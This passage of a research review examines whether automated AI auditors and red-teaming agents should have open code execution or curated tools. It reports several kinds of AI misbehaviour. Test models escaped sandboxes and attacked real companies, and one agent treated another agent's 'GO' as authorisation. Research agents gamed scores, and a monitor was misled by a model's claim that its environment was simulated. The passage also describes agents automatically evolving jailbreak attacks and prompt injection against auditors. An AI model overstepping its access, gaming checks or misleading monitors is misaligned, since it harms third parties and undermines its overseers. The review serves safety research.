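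Claude Code tested its explanation by intervening on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. The score for the overall task didn't penalise the lack of testing, since a lucky guess counts as much as a tested explanation.

This comparison supports giving an agent a procedure, but not taking away its ability to write code. Developers could let an auditor write any program and still require it to test each hypothesis before reporting it.

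Success on the artificial models did not reliably transfer to a real one. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. HyVE described eight components correctly with Claude but only one with Gemini, which had given the best explanations on the artificial models. Gemini often assumed that a component mattered when its activity only correlated with the right answer. Ten components are too few to rank Claude and Gemini, but an auditor could easily make the same mistake with a language model's activations.

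### Supplied strategies

Red-teaming agents also benefit from what people give them, as Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, found when they took their agent apart. Their auditor plays a malicious user who wants a coding agent's help with a crime, in scenarios drawn from US court records. They trained a language model for this role and gave it a toolbox of five strategies to choose from when the target refuses. A separate helper rewrites its requests. They then removed one part at a time and ran each version on ten cases against Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5:

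| Version of the auditor | Cases in which the target completed the task | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 of 10 | 8.3 |
| Without the rewriting helper | 10 of 10 | 15.8 |
| Without the strategy toolbox | 2 of 10 | 8.8 |
| Without the special training | 0 of 10 | – |

Ten cases is a small sample, but if the toolbox made no difference, a gap as large as 10 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. The last row is less informative about skill because the untrained model refused to plan the crimes.

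The toolbox result shows the value of supplied knowledge rather than the value of curated function calls. When Song and Qi removed the toolbox, the auditor lost five good strategies for responding to a refusal and gained no freedom in return. They did not test an auditor that could write code. Developers could give such an auditor the same five strategies in its instructions or in a code library.

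Prepared designs can also produce very different results. Song and Qi ran several versions of Petri against the same target, including one with a stronger auditor model, and the target refused in 79% to 97% of cases. It never refused the complete ANCHOR auditor. One curated auditor's failure is therefore poor evidence about what a better one would find. The two systems differ in their training, strategies and test environments, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

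### Agents that rewrite the attack program

The most direct test of an agent's freedom is Microsoft's *AutoRISE*, in which Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had Claude Code improve a program that generates attacks on GPT-4.1. In each five-minute cycle, the agent edited the program, a fixed test system ran it, and three judge models decided whether each attack had worked. The agent kept the edit if the overall score rose and undid it otherwise. Attack success made up 60% of the score, and the rest depended on how varied the attacks were and how many kinds of harm they covered.

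The researchers gave the agent three levels of freedom. All three versions started with the same nine attack techniques and ran for 30 cycles:

| What the agent could change | Average success in cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new text templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

The agent that could change only the settings soon found the best mixture of the starting techniques and then stopped improving. The agent that could add templates wrote seven, but each new one kept the attacks varied for only a cycle or two. The agent with full freedom wrote eight functions that built new kinds of prompt and changed how the program chose among them. Its best cycle was hardly better than the template-writing agent's, but it kept its success rate high for longer.

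This is the best available evidence that freedom to write code can help, since the model, target and scoring stayed the same. It is still limited, because Gautam and colleagues report one run at each level, against a single target. The 30 cycles within a run are not independent trials, because a lucky early edit benefits every later cycle.

Further runs suggest that the freedom to write new attacks matters most when the supplied techniques fail. Against four moderately defended models, three of the nine supplied techniques accounted for 90% of the successful attacks. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which had stronger defences, the supplied techniques worked only 1–2% of the time. The agent then added two other techniques, which accounted for 97% of the successes. It may not have invented them unaided, because its instructions included a list of attack techniques and some hints about strongly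 defended models.

The attacks collected from that second run succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 1.4% for the best of eight existing collections. The two runs together cost $116.

*Claudini* (2026) describes a similar experiment with attack algorithms, programs that automatically search for text that will defeat a model's defences. The researchers gave coding agents the code and results of 33 published algorithms. An agent would write a new algorithm, test it with a fixed amount of computing power, read the score and try again.

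One experiment targeted an OpenAI model that filters harmful requests. The best published algorithm defeated it on 47.5% of 40 queries that the agents had not seen during development. In two runs of 100 rounds each, Claude Code produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80% of the same queries. Algorithms that agents developed on other models also succeeded on all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. The best published algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after automatic tuning.

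The tuning program could only adjust the settings of published algorithms. It had 100 trials for each of 25 algorithms, but Claude Code took six experiments to beat its best result. As in AutoRISE, an agent that could rewrite the algorithm did better than a search limited to its settings.

But the agents relied heavily on published algorithms. With the whole library of them, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 (lower is better). When it started with only one, it reached 2.12, even though it could search the internet. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. Most of the improvements came from combining existing methods and tuning the result, and *Claudini* reports few new ideas.

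ANCHOR and Claudini therefore both show the value of supplied knowledge, even though the agents in Claudini could write any code. An auditor would probably do best with a library of tested methods that it can also take apart and change.

### Scripts against manual attacks

Human attackers also seem to do better with code, though the evidence is weaker. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 challenges on Crucible, a website where users try to defeat protected language models. People who used at least some automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

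The users chose whether to automate, and those who could write scripts were probably already more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison is partly between people who persisted and people who soon gave up. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster.

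*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against simple comparisons like this. Human attackers vary widely in skill, and an automated attempt takes so few resources that a program may make far more of them than a person would. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still produce many successes.

Language models can now attempt attacks without a human attacker. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark of 70 challenges, on which the best models solved up to 61%. This result shows that agents can carry out attacks, but it doesn't measure how much of their success comes from writing code.

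### Why a checkable score matters

The red-teaming agents in AutoRISE and Claudini gained a great deal from their freedom, while the interpretability agent that chose its own experiments gained almost nothing. The experiments differ in many ways, including the models and whether the agent could write code. An important difference is that the red-teaming agents could find out within minutes whether a change had worked, then keep or undo it even if they didn't understand why it worked. An agent that explains a component has no such test, because several wrong explanations may fit everything it has seen.

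The score also has to be reliable. Suppose that one in five of an agent's edits is a real improvement, and that the score correctly identifies an edit as an improvement or not with probability $a$. The share of kept edits that are real improvements is then

$$\frac{0.2a}{0.2a+0.8(1-a)}$$

If the score is right 95% of the time, about 83% of the kept edits are real improvements, but that share falls to 27% if the score is right only 60% of the time. The agent then mostly builds on mistakes, and running more experiments won't fix this.

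Gautam and colleagues had to fix their scoring before relying on it. They compared their judge models' labels with human labels on 1,100 replies and found that the judges often counted a reply as harmful when it only discussed a harmful subject. On average, only 66.5% of the replies that the judges labeled as successful attacks were actually successful. New judging instructions raised this to 91.3%. With the old instructions, the agent might have spent its 30 cycles learning to get harmless replies about weapons from GPT-4.1.

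Researchers can sometimes score explanations too. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent designs prediction models meant to be both accurate and easy to understand. To measure how understandable a model is, the researchers ask a language model numerical questions about it, which the language model must answer from a printed description alone. The researchers can run the prediction model to get the correct answers and score the responses, so the agent can use the scores to improve its designs by trial.

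Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, did something similar for features inside language models. Their agent proposes an explanation of a feature and writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 that should not. It then scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it. After up to four revisions, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model.

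The reported rates are weak evidence that the revisions improved the explanations, because each original competed with as many as four revisions. With four revisions, if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also revised its explanations with the same seven measures that were used to judge the result, so it may have learned to score well on those measures rather than to explain the features better.

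An agent's explanation can score well even when it is incomplete. Suppose a neuron in an image model responds to both trains and dogs, but an agent describes it as responding to trains. If researchers test this description only on pictures of trains and of unrelated objects such as flowers, it will seem perfect. When Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA, they pooled the test images suggested by several descriptions of each neuron, so that dog pictures suggested by one description could show that another, which mentioned only trains, was incomplete.

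An auditor may correctly predict a target model's flattery on hundreds of new prompts and still miss that the model sabotages code for one company. Researchers could pool test prompts from several auditors, but this would help only if at least one of the prompts involved that company.

The red-teaming results therefore apply best once an auditor has a hypothesis. An auditor that suspects flattery can search for prompts that produce more of it, as the agent in AutoRISE searched for better attacks. This requires a judge model that can score flattery reliably.

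A hidden motive is harder to find this way. The target that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained, for example, put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. An auditor with open code execution could quickly learn which recipe requests produced the most chocolate. But the results would look the same if the target simply liked chocolate, so the auditor could not conclude from them that it was trying to please reward models.

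## How tool access affects false alarms, lost evidence and repeatability

A detection rate measures how often auditors find the behaviours researchers planted. But someone deciding whether to release a model has to rely on a particular report, which may describe a behaviour the model doesn't have or leave out one the auditor saw.

### One audit and the next

With the sparse autoencoder tool, the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built found the opposition to AI regulation in only half its runs. A developer who ran a single audit would have had an even chance of missing it, and two developers who ran one audit each would have disagreed half the time. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that two runs disagree is $2p(1-p)$. With the activation oracle, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, so the chance of disagreement falls to 22%.

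Averages over many audits are much steadier. *ReproRepo* (2026) tested agents that look for faults in the code published with research papers. Across repeated runs, the agents' overall scores had a standard deviation of at most 2.7 percentage points. But a developer with one new model gets results from only one or a few audits, not an average over a benchmark.

Every AuditBench agent had a fixed list of functions, but the runs still differed because the agents asked different questions. An agent that writes its own analysis adds another source of variation. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents reanalysed published finance papers under many alternative choices. Other agents checked their work and first found errors that needed fixing in 49 papers. After the last check, 108 serious problems remained, 14 of which could change an estimate. The researchers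 ran each paper only once, so they don't know how closely a second set of agents would have agreed with the first.

Tested functions would prevent some of those errors, but the auditor may still ask different questions in each run. Repeating the audit helps with either kind of tool access. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a behaviour and the runs are independent, five runs have a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

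Two judges can also disagree about the same evidence. In *ReproBridge* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of research papers, and two other agents, Codex and Claude, checked whether the matching numbers were legitimate. For one set of 961 matches, Codex rejected 43 and Claude rejected none. They still agreed on the main question of whether better-prepared research materials led to more successful reproductions. A developer who changes the judge between two audits could therefore mistake a difference in the judges' strictness for a change in the model.

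### Real material for the auditor

A Petri auditor normally has to invent the target's whole environment, which can make the test easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with functions for browsing and copying them. They then showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The judge chose it in 4.6% of pairs with ordinary Petri and in 32.8% with the library.

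In these audits, the target was a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was told to fix a failing test without altering the tests. No honest change could make the test pass. The agent cheated about as often with the library as without it. Kissane and colleagues found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often with the library, but the margins of error were wide.

The library helped much less when the scenario was implausible. In a test of whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never chose the audit, even with the library. After the researchers rewrote the scenario in more detail, the judge chose the audit 15.0% of the time, and adding the library raised this only to 19.3%. The judge also noticed inconsistent tool results slightly more often with real codebases, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track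 of.

Slater and colleagues then tested whether such material changes how badly the target appears to behave. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They studied reward hacking, harmful compliance (following harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary tasks) and sycophancy (supporting a bad code change because the user insists). They ran 20 audits for each combination of behaviour, auditor-target pair and resource, and averaged the scores of three judge models.

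One resource was the codebase of a real program that checks database scripts for security problems. The other was the set of past transcripts described earlier, which came with a benchmark's abstract. These are the average reward-hacking scores, from 1 to 10:

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
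| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across the four pairs, the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.28, and the transcripts multiplied them by 24.7. If 20% of ordinary audits scored above 5 (odds of 1 to 4), the codebase would reduce that share to about 7%, and the transcripts would raise it to about 86%.

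The abstract alone produced most of the increase, probably because it described how to set up a test that the target can't pass honestly. That would also explain why the transcripts had no such effect when Slater and colleagues used the five scenarios from Kissane and colleagues. Those scenarios already call for such a test.

The codebase's effect is harder to explain. It may have limited the auditor to a setting with few chances to cheat, or the target may behave better when the work looks real. The two pairs that started at 1.7 provide little evidence either way, because their scores could hardly fall.

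On the scenarios from Kissane and colleagues, a library of codebases again clearly lowered the scores in three of four pairs. The earlier study found that the library made no significant difference, but the results may differ partly because the two studies scored audits differently. When Slater and colleagues rescored the same audits with the earlier study's yes-or-no rule, the drop was no longer significant. That rule is less sensitive than a ten-point scale, and it doesn't count cheating if the simulated user has pressed the target to make the tests pass by any means.

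Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. For instance, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. With 20 audits per combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Changing the auditor can matter as much as changing its resources. When the auditor had no extra resources, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for reward hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and 4.8 with another copy of Grok. The scenario also affects scores. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had auditors take over real coding sessions partway through and steer them towards one of three situations. A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals and more realistic than audits built from scratch. Lim and Neo scored three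 models from 1 to 10 for doing more than the user had asked. Each model's average varied by about half a point or more across the situations, while the models differed by at most 0.43 within any one situation.

All the auditors in these experiments used curated functions, and their results still weren't robust. Results might vary even more if an auditor had open code execution and internet access, because it could search for a codebase to use or read the benchmark's abstract online. With curated tools, a researcher chooses one codebase for all the audits. This is better for comparing models, but if that codebase suppresses cheating, every model will look safer than it is.

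### Evidence lost on the way to the report

An auditor can produce clear evidence of a dangerous behaviour and still fail to report it, as happened in the saboteur audit by Treutlein and colleagues. The audit covered three sabotaging versions of a Claude model and two harmless ones. The saboteurs would, for example, delete data or break code, but the researchers had not trained them to hide it. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, along with a summary report and average scores for each model.

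Working alone, the automated auditor found only one of the three saboteurs, the one that researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, the report didn't mention sabotage, and the average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models. Yet in one transcript, a saboteur reasoned openly about its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged such cases correctly, but the final report left them out.

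A human researcher had two hours to examine the results and identified all five models correctly. He read the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour, and found many of the incriminating ones among those that scored high for bizarre behaviour. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%.

Averages hide rare events even when every score is right. Suppose 1,000 ordinary transcripts score 2 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing five of them with clear cases of sabotage that score 10 raises the average to about 2.04, an increase smaller than the standard error of about 0.05. The noise was worse than usual in the saboteur audit because all five models, including the harmless ones, often misbehaved erratically.

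A developer could write a function that returns the highest-scoring transcripts instead of an average, but an agent may not use them well. The AuditBench agent, for example, did worse with a selection of Petri transcripts than with chat alone.

With code, an auditor could also group the transcripts by seed and list every scenario in which one model behaved far worse than the others. Code could help it detect behaviour that looks innocent in any single transcript. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model could do slightly bad work that looks like honest mistakes, which auditors might detect only by measuring its average performance over many tasks. They had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively with the tools they had. An auditor that can write and run its own tests is better equipped to measure average performance, though it still has to think of doing so.

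Evidence can also be lost before anyone reads it. The agent in Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of Claude's four break-ins into outside systems because it had overlooked a whole set of tests with internet access. Those tests were not among the 141,000 transcripts, so a more careful reading would not have revealed the break-in. Anthropic came across the set in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

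A prepared function that listed every test machine with an internet connection might have prevented that mistake, if its records were complete. Curation therefore mostly changes how evidence is lost. A fixed summary drops the same kind of evidence in every audit, while programs written for individual audits may each drop something different. Either way, researchers need the full transcripts to look for what the report omitted.

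### When most alarms are false

Rare behaviours create the opposite problem. Take the earlier example of a target that misbehaves on 1 in 500 prompts. If the auditor sends 2,000 and the judge model catches all four true cases, its 1% error rate on the other 1,996 replies still makes about 20 of its 24 flags false:

$$\frac{0.01\times 1{,}996}{4+0.01\times 1{,}996}\approx 0.83$$

The judge classifies 99% of replies correctly, but 83% of its flags are false. Sending more prompts produces more true cases but doesn't change the share of flags that are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in content moderation. If 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

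The auditor may only want to know how common the behaviour is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's errors make rare things look too common and common things look too rare, and shows how to correct for this. If the judge flags a share $m$ of all replies, catches a share $r$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the standard estimate of the true rate is

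$$\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

Here $m$ is about 1.2%, $f$ is 1% and $r$ is 1, which gives the correct rate of 0.2%. But the estimate depends heavily on $f$. If the researchers believed $f$ was 0.8%, they would get 0.4%, twice the true rate. If they measured $f$ by having people check 500 harmless replies, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, which is larger than the rate they are trying to estimate.

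Testing the flagged cases again is usually more useful. For each of the 24, the auditor could write ten fresh prompts on the same subject and keep the case only if the judge flags at least three of the ten replies. If a true case recurs on half of the fresh prompts, it has about a 95% chance of passing. A false flag that was a random slip has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing. The auditor would probably keep all four true cases and discard all 20 false ones, using 240 extra prompts.

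The retest can't be relied on to catch false alarms if the judge's mistakes aren't random. Suppose the judge counts a reply as flattery whenever the target quotes a favourable book review. It will make the same mistake on fresh requests for book reviews. Some tools also create recurring false alarms, such as the false confessions under honesty steering.

A control model helps with these cases. This is a model as similar to the target as possible but without the suspected behaviour, such as an earlier version. The auditor tests it with the same prompts, tools and judge. If it also gets flagged for quoting book reviews, the flag is not evidence against the target.

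In the first round, the target would have about 24 flags and the control about 20. That difference could easily be due to chance, so comparing first-round flags would not be enough. On the 240 fresh prompts, the target would have about 22 flags and the control about two.

Researchers also have to choose the control carefully. The two harmless models in the saboteur audit behaved noticeably worse than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Treutlein and colleagues had compared every model only with the released version, the harmless ones would have looked suspicious too.

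An auditor can also raise false alarms by testing too many ideas. With code, it could check 800 replies for 200 possible patterns, such as whether the target flatters doctors more than lawyers. Suppose five of the patterns are real and the auditor finds them all, while each of the other 195 has a 5% chance of looking real by accident. It would report about ten false patterns along with the five real ones, even if the judge made no mistakes. An auditor that had to request each comparison separately would probably test fewer patterns, though it would also miss some of the real ones.

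Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this kind of search produces false findings. They used several automated methods, including an investigator agent with a research log, to look for patterns in the behaviour of text and image models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. None of the methods included a statistical test, and each reported whatever its agent judged to be a pattern. The researchers then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that about 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

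Their first remedy was a formal version of the retest. The agent spends half its queries looking for patterns and the other half testing them on fresh prompts, and the required strength of evidence depends on how many patterns it is allowed to report. This reduced the share of false discoveries to about 10%, their target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries.

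Madras and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a method called DISCO, which lets the agent decide as it goes how many patterns to test. In one version, the part of the agent that chooses the next pattern receives only a rough measure of the evidence so far and never the target's replies. Another version gives the agent the exact strength of the evidence and details of the replies, but has a weaker mathematical guarantee.

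Curated functions don't reduce the judge's errors, so a prepared function that sends 2,000 prompts still leads to the same 20 false flags. But they can make the retest and the control compulsory. A developer could require a fixed confirmation function to check every finding, including those the auditor reached through open code execution.

AuditBench gives no evidence on which arrangement produces fewer false alarms, because its scoring doesn't penalise wrong predictions.

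### Results that don't count

Some results are invalid because the agent broke the rules to get them. The best figures on this come from agents that were improving models, not auditing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce problems such as sycophancy and deception. The agents wrote their own training code, and a separate program scored the trained models on safety benchmarks.

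After the runs, a monitor read all 1,601 trajectories, including the agents' reasoning, and a second model reviewed the ones it flagged. They found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. There were three main kinds, and some trajectories involved more than one:

- In 26 of the 39 (67%), the agent resubmitted a method it hadn't changed, hoping that random variation would give it a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
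- In 10 (26%), it created training data that imitated the format of the benchmark.
- In 8 (21%), it tried to disguise a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would approve its plan.

Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None was among the methods the researchers reported as their best. The true rate of cheating could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

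The monitor's design also shows one way to avoid losing evidence. It splits a long trajectory into chunks and uses the highest suspicion score of any chunk, so averaging can't hide one clear offence. This also raises more false alarms. If each chunk independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the monitor would flag about 39% of honest 50-chunk trajectories, which makes the second review essential.

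These agents could choose their own methods and write a lot of code, but they had no control over the measurement. They never saw the test questions, and the scoring program accepted only methods whose code a reviewer had approved. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. These rules blocked several easy ways to fake a score.

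But the most common kind of cheating required only permission to use a legitimate function more than once. An auditor with curated functions could do the same by repeating a scenario until the judge gave the desired score. If a harmless target has a 5% chance of failing each time, there is about a 51% chance of at least one failure in 14 attempts. A report that described only that failure could match the transcript and still mislead readers about the target. Readers could see the other 13 attempts if every attempt were recorded in a log outside the auditor's control.

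Auditors may have less reason to cheat than these agents did, because they usually have no score to improve during the audit. That would change if developers rewarded them for finding problems or for finding none.

An audit can also be invalid without cheating. In one audit by Slater and colleagues, the auditor wrote its function calls as ordinary text, so the program running it never carried them out. With no audit to review, the judges gave the lowest possible score, which a perfectly behaved target would also receive. In the tests of harmful compliance, the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the auditor's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, but only when the auditor had no codebase. The researchers left that auditor out of the analysis. If they had recorded the blocked audits as low scores, the codebase would have appeared to make the targets more harmful.

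Both of those failures happened with curated functions. A fixed list of functions gives an auditor fewer chances to tamper with the measurement, but the program running the audit still has to record a failed test as missing, not as a pass.

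## What open execution puts at risk and what sandboxes contain

An auditor that can run any program can do damage beyond a wrong report. Suppose the auditor studying flattery has a notebook, an internet connection, the weights of an unreleased target and a copy of its training data, and keeps its results and its log in the same folder. One mistaken command could delete the log or overwrite the scores. The auditor could upload the weights to a public website, or paste someone's private messages from the training data into a search engine to find their source. It could send unwanted traffic to other people's computers. A faulty loop that made 800,000 requests instead of 800, at one cent each, would cost $8,000.

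Least privilege, the principle behind OWASP's advice on tools, limits such damage by giving each program only the access it needs. The flattery comparison needs a connection to the target, a judge model and somewhere to save results, but not the internet, the training data or permission to change old results. Least privilege is harder to apply when researchers want the auditor to follow unexpected leads, because they can't list everything it will need, though they can still specify what must stay off limits.

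### Test environments that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, according to the company's first statement, OpenAI (2026). It did let them reach an internal service for installing software, through which they escaped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

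Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause, a misconfiguration that left the internet connection open in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The models had been told they had no internet access and were trying to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found that in four of the runs, the model recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

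At first, Anthropic thought the models had sincerely mistaken the internet for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. About six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

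The same problem at Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes some of them taking sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

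Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of these events below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and they usually occurred after hundreds of turns. But companies run thousands of simulations before releasing a model. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 runs have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

In an August letter about the Meta case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

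### What the incidents suggest about auditors

All of these agents were models undergoing cybersecurity tests, not auditors, and some of their usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. An auditor looking for flattery is not told to break into anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. The incidents therefore don't show how often an auditor would attack an outside system.

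The configuration mistakes carry over more directly to auditors. An open connection is available to any agent in the sandbox, and an auditor with code execution could use it by accident.

An agent may also look for a way around its limits when it can't finish its task honestly. Anthropic tested this in simulations of ordinary software and data work, where the only way to finish was to probe or cross the sandbox's boundary. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 15%, while Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried. In the OpenAI incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

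An auditor can easily be given an impossible task, such as when it is told to find a hidden behaviour in a target that is actually a harmless control. It might then search the researchers' files for the answer, or look online for the paper that describes the planted behaviour. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Researchers can't promise that every audit target has a hidden behaviour, but they can tell the auditor that "nothing found" is an acceptable result.

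Anthropic recommends stating a sandbox's limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claiming that there is no internet access. If the claim is false, an agent that reaches a real website may conclude that the website is fake. The instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured.

In one respect, auditors should be easier to supervise than the models in these tests. Irregular explains that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to attack something. An auditor studying flattery has no reason to scan other computers, so an alarm about scanning would deserve immediate attention.

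### Instructions in the target's replies

The more an auditor is allowed to run, the more harm it could do by obeying text in a target's reply. Suppose a reply ends with a note saying that the test is over and the reviewer should now clear the results folder. An auditor with only Petri's standard functions can't do that, but one with a shell might delete the results. If it also had internet access, it might first send them to an address in the note.

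The OpenAI incident shows that one model's text can override another's judgement. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. However, OpenAI also describes other agents that read the board, decided that the activity was wrong and refused to take part.

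A model's text can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, later run on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted that claim. After the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A judge model that reads a target's explanations could make the same mistake.

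The target can sometimes cause harm without persuading anyone. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent's security depends on how the software around the model turns text into actions, so a harmless-looking reply can still cause a harmful operation. For example, if an auditor's script pastes each reply into a command without treating it as plain data, the computer may execute part of the reply. Lv and colleagues confirmed 44 vulnerabilities of various kinds in five widely used coding agents, which developers had worked on for far longer than an auditor spends on a script.

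Some audits, such as the earlier comparison of software written for different companies, also require running code that the target wrote. Because the auditor suspects the target of sabotage, that code should run in a separate sandbox, away from the auditor's notes and results.

Researchers can reduce the risk further by separating reading from acting. A judge model with no tools could read the 800 replies and pass on only a score from 1 to 10 for each. A score can't contain an instruction to delete a folder, although the target's replies might still lead the judge to give a wrong one. As with a program that returns only an average, the auditor would miss anything else odd in the replies. The auditor could read a small sample in a session without code execution, then write its next program from notes that a person or a filter has checked.

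### The layers of a sandbox

A sandbox combines several kinds of restriction, and a gap in one can undo the others. UK AISI provides sandboxes for Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation by which tools an agent may use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the agent can reach over a network. On this view, limiting an agent to a short list of functions is itself a form of isolation, which researchers can combine with the other two.

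The process layer keeps the auditor's programs apart from everything else on the machine. Many sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and processes but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a stronger design that gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation for Inspect warns against relying on a restricted user account inside a container, because a capable model may gain full control of the container.

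The safest approach is to copy only the files the audit needs into the sandbox. Inspect creates a new sandbox for every test, so one run can't read or damage another's files. This also keeps results independent when 16 auditors investigate the same target, because one auditor can't find another's notes and repeat its conclusion.

Network access should be off unless the audit needs it. Inspect's automatically generated configuration for Docker, a common container program, turns it off. But UK AISI points out that a researcher's own configuration file replaces the generated one, including the line that blocks the network. Docker then allows outgoing internet access by default. A researcher who writes a configuration file only to give the auditor more memory could accidentally connect it to the internet.

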